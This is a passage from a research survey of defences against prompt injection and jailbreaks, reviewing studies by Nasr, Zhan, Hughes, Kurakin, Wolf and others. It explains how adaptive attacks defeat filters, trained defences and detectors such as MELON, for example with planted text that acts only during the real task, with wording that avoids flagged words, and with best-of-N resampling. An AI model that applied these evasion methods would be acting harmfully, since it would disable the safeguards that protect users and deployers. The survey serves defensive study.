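A successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model is still following the request and carries out the malicious step to fulfil it.

Spotlighting has a different weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in incoming emails. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of familiar attack phrases, so it does less to stop an attacker who avoids those phrases. The version Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, which are symbols placed around the text. Hines and colleagues had themselves recommended against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the prompt can insert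 matching ones. Nasr and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about encoding, the version Hines and colleagues considered best for capable models.

The third prompting defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) used gradients to search for 20 tokens that make the model more likely to refuse when added after the user's message. During the search, they repeatedly generated new jailbreaks against the current tokens. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, they reported attack success rates of 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama 2. RPO was much less effective on HarmBench, which has more requests and more kinds of attack, reducing the average attack success rate from 48.0% to 29.6% on the open model Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4.

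Nasr and colleagues' attacks on RPO succeeded in 98% of cases on HarmBench with reinforcement learning and 96% with GCG. When Zhou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps against a model protected by RPO, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases. The two teams used different sets of requests, but a gap this large suggests that Zhou and colleagues' test was weak. Their theory is consistent with such a failure, since the protection it predicts may shrink when the real attacker is stronger than the one used in the search.

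### Training the model

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train a model on examples of prompt injection, on the assumption that it will then resist new ones. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate channels. Reserved tokens mark the boundary, and a filter removes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. The model then trains on data that contains extra instructions and learns to ignore them.

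StruQ kept the success rate of all manual attacks below 2%. But Chen and colleagues also reported success rates of 9% for an attack that used a language model to write prompts and 58% for GCG. These results showed from the start that StruQ could not stop a determined attacker. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case. It placed text written in the style of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) inside the data channel, and the model followed it.

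Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to a planted one. Their method improves on SecAlign, which cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's practice injections always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, including users' real requests. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start and uses the model's own earlier answers as training targets. With these changes, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks.

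AgentDojo's static attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 1.9% of cases, and the search attack succeeded in 96%. Chen and colleagues had measured a 47.1% success rate with GCG on another benchmark, and they write in the current version of their paper that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Likewise, *SecAlign* (2024) did not present the earlier method as a complete solution on its own.

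Nasr and colleagues explain these failures by analogy with image classifiers, where training on weak or ready-made attacks gives little protection against new ones. They apply the same explanation to the third trained defence, Circuit Breakers, but it fits less well, because Circuit Breakers trains mainly on harmful replies instead of attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, minimised

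$$c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\big)+c_r\,\|h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\|_2$$

Here h_old is the original model's internal state on a piece of text, h_new is the retrained model's state on the same text, and c_s and c_r are weights that change during training. On harmful text, the first term pushes h_new to a right angle to h_old, so that the model writes nonsense or a refusal instead of continuing the text. On harmless text, the second term keeps h_new close to h_old.

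Zou and colleagues argued that this defence should work against any attack, since every successful jailbreak must end in a harmful reply. Across the HarmBench attacks they chose, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. A month later, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by optimising the numbers that represent the input inside the model. An attacker can do this only with their own copy of the model, and Schwinn cautioned that the result might not carry over to ordinary text. The reinforcement-learning attack has since reached 100% on HarmBench with ordinary text. The defence probably failed because the harmful replies used in training did not cover all the internal states from which the model can write one, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

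### Filters on incoming text

Four defences put a separate detector in front of the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned to tell attacks from ordinary text. PromptGuard, for example, has 86 million weights, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Google has not published how the fourth, Model Armor, works. Nasr and colleagues measured the following rates on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

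| Filter | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly affected even the static attack. PIGuard did best against both attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduce usefulness, but PromptGuard lowered this agent's usefulness by only two points and that of the other models they tested by at most about five.

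A filter works only if planted instructions look different from ordinary text. *InjecGuard* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on PIGuard, shows that Protect AI's filter and an earlier version of PromptGuard had learned to associate words such as "ignore" with attacks, and flagged harmless sentences containing them. The search attack avoided such words. One text that got past Protect AI's filter read like a routine company policy about deleting a temporary file. Whether a note like that is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, so a filter that checks only the note can't block it without also blocking many legitimate ones.

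The search attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, information an outsider often would not have. The contestants had less feedback and still got 123 injections past the filters. The contestants' success rates are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no filter and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter can hardly make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. The study did not test the larger classifiers that AI companies build for their own products.

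### Hidden checks

The last two defences run a test that the attacker's text is supposed to fail. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tell a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key doesn't appear in the output, the detector has presumably followed instructions in that text instead. They fine-tuned the detector to be unusually easy to hijack, using attacks that they kept adapting to it during training. It missed at most 7% of injections in their main tests.

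DataSentinel works only if any text that diverts the main model also diverts the detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that it works less well when the attacker's task is the same kind as the user's. Nasr and colleagues beat it even when the tasks differed, by getting a model meant to judge sentiment to sort spam instead, and a model meant to sort spam to judge sentiment. The detector missed every attack, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. A successful text redefined the model's task, treating sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam, rather than ordering the model to abandon the task.

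In MELON, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, the agent runs a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the content. If both runs make similar tool calls, the calls must come from something in the content, and MELON raises an alarm. The method assumes that after a successful injection

$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{request},\text{content})\approx P(\text{action}\mid\text{content})$$

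The agent's next action no longer depends on what the user asked for. Combined with a prompting defence, MELON reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 0.32%.

An attacker can break this assumption by planting text that tells the agent to take the malicious action only if it is working on the user's task, and to do something harmless if it is summarising, so that the second run shows nothing malicious. The search attacker soon found this trick once it had the details of MELON, which raised its success rate on Llama 3.3 from 76% to the 95% mentioned earlier. Without those details, it had found texts that happened to work only in the first run.

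MELON did make the attack harder for human attackers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of contestants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. A company that closes an account after a few suspicious attempts would benefit a lot from that reduction, even though a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

### An earlier test of eight agent defences

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with attack success rates above 50% against each. They attacked two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 100 test cases in which planted text is meant to make the agent misuse a tool or leak private data. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and used versions of GCG or a related method.

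They matched each attack to the weak point of the defence:

- One detector was a small fine-tuned model, and another was the agent's own model, prompted to say whether the text contained an attack. The attack on each searched for a string that made the agent obey and also made the detector answer that the text was safe. On Vicuna, the fine-tuned detector's detection rate fell from 61% to 1%.
- A third detector flagged improbable text, and it caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings. An attack that built more natural sentences reduced this to 1%.
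- One defence paraphrased outside text to destroy such strings. The attack added a second string that made the paraphraser reproduce the first.
- The other four were warnings in the prompt, delimiters, a repeated user request and training on failed attacks. Plain GCG was enough for these, as long as it ran against the defended agent.

Without a defence, the Llama agent followed only 9% of planted instructions under a weak attack. Under adaptive attack, it followed more than half, whichever of the tested defences it used. The strings that worked best against a defence were in most cases the ones optimised against it, so a test with strings made for another defence would have been too easy.

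Zhan and colleagues made a generous assumption that attackers have full access to a small model, and they did not measure how the defences affect ordinary tasks. The search attack, however, needed no gradients and worked on much larger commercial models. The two studies also both tested Protect AI's filter and Prompt Sandwiching, which failed in each.

### Large budgets and combined defences

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can beat it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors. A company with few likely attackers may reasonably also care how much an attack costs.

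The search attack needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to its first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, excluding cases where it never succeeded. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its limit of 800. The objection to large budgets applies more to the reinforcement-learning attack, which requires training a model.

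The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because some were tested on HarmBench, some on AgentDojo and others on simpler tests, with different attackers. They still show that a static test reveals little about a defence's robustness. On AgentDojo, the static attack had a 0% success rate against twelve setups, each a model with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded 47% to 89% of the time against the same setups.

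The study tested each defence mainly on its own, but it also includes some combinations. Meta-SecAlign is a retrained Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows what happens when a developer adds training to another defence:

| Added defence | Search success on Llama 3.3 | Median queries | Search success on Meta-SecAlign | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
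| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 99% | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 17 | 99% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

Training made the attacker work two to six times as long for a first success, but it noticeably lowered the final success rate only with MELON. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If an attack beats one layer 94% of the time and another 96%, and the layers fail independently, it beats both about 90% of the time. Combining two weak layers therefore helps only slightly, and layering helps much more if at least one layer stops most attacks by itself.

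Nasr and colleagues also write that their attacks got past several filters combined, but they give no figures for systems with three or more layers. They did not test account monitoring or human approval of risky actions. They also left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted content, because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. Those designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often must read something before deciding what to do.

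## How attack success grows with queries, compute and attacker skill

The value of a large query budget, such as Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack, depends on how often a single try works and on whether the attacker learns from failures. In the simplest case, the attacker learns nothing. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

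$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.996% chance in 1,000.

### When some requests are harder than others

In practice p differs between requests. A model may give way on one request after a few tries and on another almost never. Suppose that p follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% but puts many requests close to zero. The share of requests still unbroken after k tries is then

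$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\cdot 99(1-p)^{98}\,dp=\frac{99}{99+k}$$

| Tries per request | Unbroken if every request has p = 1% | Unbroken if p varies around a mean of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, and each further attempt on the remaining ones has a tiny chance of success. A tester who tried each request once would measure a 1% success rate in both cases and could not tell them apart.

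By the same formula, if a defence lowers the mean of p to 0.1%, with p following Beta(1, 999), the share of requests left unbroken falls to 9% after about 10,000 tries instead of 1,000. An attacker who can make ten times as many tries therefore cancels the improvement. If the developer can enforce a limit of ten tries per attacker, 91% of requests stay unbroken even without the better defence.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

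*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as odd capitalisation or scrambled letters, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked each of 159 HarmBench requests once, unaltered, it gave a harmful answer 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with up to 100 altered versions of each, and on 78% with up to 10,000. With up to 10,000 versions, it also succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 52% of requests to a model protected by Circuit Breakers. All of these models are now old, but attack success on newer models rises with the number of attempts in a similar way.

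Over 500 tries, randomly altered text requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeats of the original wording. Success also depends on chance, because a model generates its words partly at random. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

They found that success followed an approximate power law in the number of tries N:

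$$-\log(\text{ASR})\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. When ASR is close to 1, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken, so the formula describes the same slow decline as 99/(99 + k), where b is 1. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28. Multiplying the number of tries by 100 therefore divides −log(ASR) by only 3.6, and if the pattern continued, a million tries would break about 93% of the requests.

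A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the attack success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A developer could use such a fit to estimate how often an attacker with more resources would succeed. But the predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates.

### Why a power law, and whether it holds

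The power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that all k tries fail on any one request shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on Hughes and colleagues' data and found exponential decline on each request, as expected. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from the requests with very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to

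$$p^{\,b-1}$$

A Beta(α, β) distribution has this shape with b = α, and the example above has α = 1. A smaller b means that more requests have success probabilities very close to zero, so the attacker progresses more slowly.

Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it is consistent with the explanation. Its attack success rate rose faster than any power law. The attacker succeeded on every request in the set within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise.

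*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the law is a power law. In Biroli's model, p varies between requests in a roughly log-normal way, so fewer requests have a p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises slowly with the number of tries. Fitted to the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 after 100 tries and 1.5 after 10,000. Predictions based on at most 100 altered versions of each request remained accurate at 10,000. Most of these experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights, but the structure of Biroli's model also held for changes to the text.

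If Biroli is right, a developer who forecasts by extending a fixed power law from a small test will underestimate how often an attacker with a large budget succeeds. Hughes and colleagues saw this error on their most vulnerable models. Very long runs are also hard to interpret because a test set is finite. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve must turn exponential whatever the true spread of p. Biroli suggests that this explains an earlier report of exponential growth at large budgets.

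### Learning from failed attempts

Best-of-N discards everything an attacker could learn from a refusal. An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next attempt can make p rise along the way, and the chance of success becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

where p_i is the chance that try i works if all earlier tries have failed. Suppose it starts at 1% and increases by a tenth of a percentage point with every failure. After 100 tries, the chance that none has worked is about 0.2%, against 37% if p had stayed at 1%. The gain is largest on hard requests, where an attacker who doesn't learn keeps drawing from the same tiny p.

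Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacker gets feedback after each attempt, at equal numbers of queries. The attacker was a language model with no special training for the task, and it had to write a message that made a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its system or developer prompt. Sequential attempts succeeded more often, and their advantage was greatest at high query counts.

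A better starting prompt also reduces the number of queries an attack needs. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of compliance before each altered request, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Sixteen agents against one model

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind took sequential refinement further in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 simulated tasks in which a model calls tools for a user. The attacker controls part of the last tool's reply and tries to make the model call an unrelated tool. In one task, the user books a chemistry tutor and the attacker tries to make the model call a tool that records blood pressure and heart rate.

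The target actions are deliberately harmless, so the tests measure only whether a model follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. If the planted command were to steal data, a model might refuse because it recognises theft, without noticing that the command came from an unauthorised source. Because the targets are harmless, the results don't measure how often attacks would cause real damage, though Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can chain harmless-looking steps into a harmful attack.

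The attack runs as follows:

1. Eight teams of two agents start work on the same task. Each team gets a description of one attack strategy, taken from a database of strategies that worked before.
2. Each agent writes a candidate text, tests it on the target and receives a score. Calling the right tool earns 0.4 points, and correct arguments earn the rest.
3. Agents post notes for their teammates, read summaries of the other teams' notes and look up the best candidates so far.
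4. The search stops when one candidate produces the exact tool call, or when every agent has used its 20 tests. That makes at most 320 queries per task.

Kurakin and colleagues report resistance, which is the share of tasks on which no attempt succeeded. The targets reasoned at length before acting, and the attacker could not see that reasoning.

| Target | Attacker Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
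|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A test that stopped at 150 queries, or that used a weaker attacker, would have made Gemini 4 Argon look much safer than it is. At 150 queries, it resisted every attack from the three Flash attackers. With Argon itself as the attacker, resistance fell to 87% at 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

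The extra queries did more than independent tries could be expected to do. If the attempts on each task had been independent, then for any spread of p the share unbroken after 320 queries would be at least

$$0.87^{\,320/150}\approx 74\%$$

The measured 66% is lower, which suggests later attempts were better than earlier ones. With only 100 tasks, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The main tests did not use the strongest version of the attack, because they kept the database of strategies frozen. When the attackers started with an empty database and added each success to it, so that later tasks benefited from earlier ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to Argon at 150 queries dropped from 34% to 5%. Kurakin and colleagues do not report this test with Argon as the target.

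However, they switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In one smaller experiment, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and succeeded on six within 25 queries. That is far below the near-total success in the table. But the attacker was also the weaker GLM-5.3, the budget was much smaller and the goals were openly malicious, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the outer defences.

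### The gap between attacker and target

Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 82% of attacks at 150 queries when the attacker was another copy of itself, but only 31% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues read the attack logs and found that Argon's agents moved to promising strategies sooner and were better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

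Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had looked for a general rule. They ran four kinds of automated jailbreak on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The attackers were open models whose safety training they had removed, so that a refusal to take part would not count as a lack of skill. As a measure of capability they used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. For an attacker with score a and a target with score t, the capability gap is

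$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the median fit across targets was

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

When the attacker and target have equal scores, 31% of attacks succeed. An attacker that scores 62% succeeds about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%. If the scores are swapped, it succeeds about 80% of the time.

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assumed a human score of 89.8%, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%. The prediction has some support, since Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those are old attacks replayed on new models, and a person working on the new model directly might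 do better. People also carry a trick from one request to the next, which the four automated attacks could not do.

In the newer results, a sufficiently stronger attacker breaks more targets, as the rule predicts, but the capability gap alone is a poor guide to how many. When each Gemini model attacked its own copy, the gap was always zero, yet resistance at 150 queries ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 score well on ordinary benchmarks but resisted almost no attacks. Safety training presumably explains much of this spread. Panfilov and colleagues had already found four early Llama models that were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, and left them out of the median fit.

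Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues found that models' success as attackers correlated more closely with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the scientific and technical parts, perhaps because persuasion matters. Kurakin and colleagues instead link success to hacking ability. Gemini 4 Argon was by far the best of their five attackers and scored 87% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other four scored between 22% and 54%. The link is weak among those four, since Kimi K3 did about as well as GLM-5.3 at attacking despite a much lower ExploitBench score. Training can also separate attacking skill from general ability. OpenAI's GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and outperforms it as an attacker at the same number of queries.

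### Giving the defender more time to think

Defenders can also use more computing power, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Results were similar when the attacker planted instructions on web pages. In a few cases, a little reasoning raised the success rate at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions.

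These tasks had one clearly correct answer. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle what an unclear rule forbids. On requests for help with misuse, more reasoning did little to stop an attacker that could reword the request up to 25 times. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent, and the model then gave general information that the automated judge counted as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and OpenAI's policies. If they are right, the test is weak evidence about robustness either way.

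Longer reasoning made the model harder, but not prohibitively hard, for human attackers to break. Forty testers, who did not know which setting they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average was near 16 at each of the three levels in between. An attacker may try to make the model reason less. One prompt designed to do this worked on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview, and a developer could detect the attack by looking for unusually short reasoning.

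*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. It also became better at not revealing a secret key in its prompt. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed in any model. The attacks were static, so the gains may not hold against adaptive ones.

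The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. If each reasoning token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

The repeated-tries formula applies here too, except that the model itself makes the tries. For one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret key has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted command does no harm if the model considers it and then rejects it.

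Visible reasoning also gives an attacker feedback. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the target's reasoning, resistance at 150 queries fell from 73% to 61% for another copy of Flash and from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Extra reasoning seems to help most where a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions only on inputs that resemble its training data. Adversarial training widens that range, and in the paper's experiments, less robust models benefited from reasoning when the attack was limited to smaller changes. If so, extra reasoning can't replace robust training. The table above is consistent with this, since all its targets reasoned at length and most still failed on nearly every task.

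### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no amount of training can make a model safe against every prompt. Their result is often summarised as the claim that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has a non-zero probability of showing.

They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

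$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well, and α, the initial weight of the bad component, may be tiny. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

- After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ. The bad component never recovers.
- The two components remain distinguishable. When P₋ writes the text, the logarithm of how much more likely each new sentence is under P₋ than under P₊ exceeds some β > 0 on average.

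By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad component to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. After enough sentences the odds favour P₋ however small α was, and the model continues as P₋ would. For any ε > 0, a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the average score below γ + ε.

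The length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behaviour rarer helps little. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models. With log(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about five sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add fewer than three. In the same framework, a fixed safety prompt increases the length the attacker needs in proportion to the safety prompt's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences.

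The popular summary omits how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. A model that ignores its prompt and always gives a bad answer 1% of the time has a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, but no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. It doesn't fit the mixture the theorem assumes, because nothing in the prompt shifts it towards one component. A model that can return to good behaviour after a run of bad text doesn't fit either, and developers try to train that ability. The theorem also covers only models whose weights and internal states are not adjusted while they run.

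Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to write disagreeable statements and fed its output to the ordinary chat version. After a few sentences, the chat version began to write disagreeable statements too. The prediction held for that behaviour, which is much milder than helping with a weapon.

The theorem bounds the length of a prompt that works, but not how hard it is to find one. The proof draws the prompt from P₋, which an attacker doesn't have. The fine-tuned substitute worked, but building one requires a suitable model to train and examples of the bad behaviour, and it may be a poor match for a closed model. Under the theorem, a five-sentence prompt could take ten queries to find or ten billion. The theorem also covers only the model, so it doesn't show whether a separate filter would catch several sentences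 of openly bad text before they reached the model.

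## Training a model against an attacker that learns alongside it

Developers can also use the automated attackers that break a model to generate examples for training it. They have mostly used a fixed collection of attacks, prepared before training. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the largest published attempt to use an attacker that keeps learning instead.

### What a fixed collection teaches

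*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on a fixed collection of prompt injections. The team wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools, then ran automated attackers to produce thousands of successful injections. They trained the model on these injections, each paired with a safe reply that did only what the user had asked.

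The team first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts with injections built against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and succeeded 18% of the time on the new one. Then the team ran the attackers again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5. The goal was to make the model leak a passport number through an email or a calendar entry:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
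|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (plain language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (plain language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated the attacks made of random tokens, which look unlike anything a user would write. It did much less against TAP, especially in the calendar scenario, which used a tool missing from the training data. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the three attack methods used in testing also helped produce the training attacks. The team calls adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. Warning the model in its prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%, but would also hinder users who want to share their own data.

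Training on a fixed set of attacks rewards a model for resisting those attacks, which it can do by learning what they have in common, such as their wording. SecAlign's model, for instance, learned to ignore whatever came last in its input. Once a model resists every attack in the set, it has nothing more to learn from the set, even if other attacks still work.

Adversarial training of image classifiers computes a new attack on the current weights at every step, as the min-max objective requires. It uses gradients to find these attacks, but gradients are a poor guide for text. For language models, another model can learn to find new attacks instead.

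### Teaching a model to attack

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained such an attacker on a single server. Their method, RL-Hammer, teaches the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite a malicious goal as an injection. The attacker writes eight versions for each goal. A version earns a reward r of 1 if the target takes the intended action and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes version i more or less likely according to

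$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight versions. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward and the attacker learns nothing. Against a target that gives way once in a thousand attempts, this happens in more than 99% of groups.

Wen and colleagues solved the problem by training the attacker on an easy target and a robust one together. An attack that beats both earns a reward of 1, one that beats only the robust target earns α, and one that beats only the easy target earns 1 − α. The attacker learns on the easy target first, and some of what it learns also works on the robust one. It succeeded in 98% of test cases on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5, where ready-made attacks had succeeded in at most 3%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes another trained attacker that needed less access and fewer queries and still succeeded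 in 22% of cases against Meta-SecAlign.

In these two studies, the target stayed the same while the attacker learned. In self-play, the defender trains at the same time, so the attacker has to keep finding new weaknesses.

### A rule for the defender to learn

Self-play needs a clear definition of failure. For prompt injection, OpenAI uses an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text a model reads from highest to lowest as the system prompt, the developer, the user and the output of tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source. Unlike a rule about harmful content, this rule doesn't require judging whether a request is dangerous.

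Some of OpenAI's training tasks are simple enough for a program to grade. For example, the system prompt may tell the model never to reveal a PIN, or to answer only in a fixed format, and the attacker writes a user message to try to make the model disobey.

Training on the hierarchy without a strong attacker left GPT-5.1 vulnerable. Wallace and colleagues found that it resisted only 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

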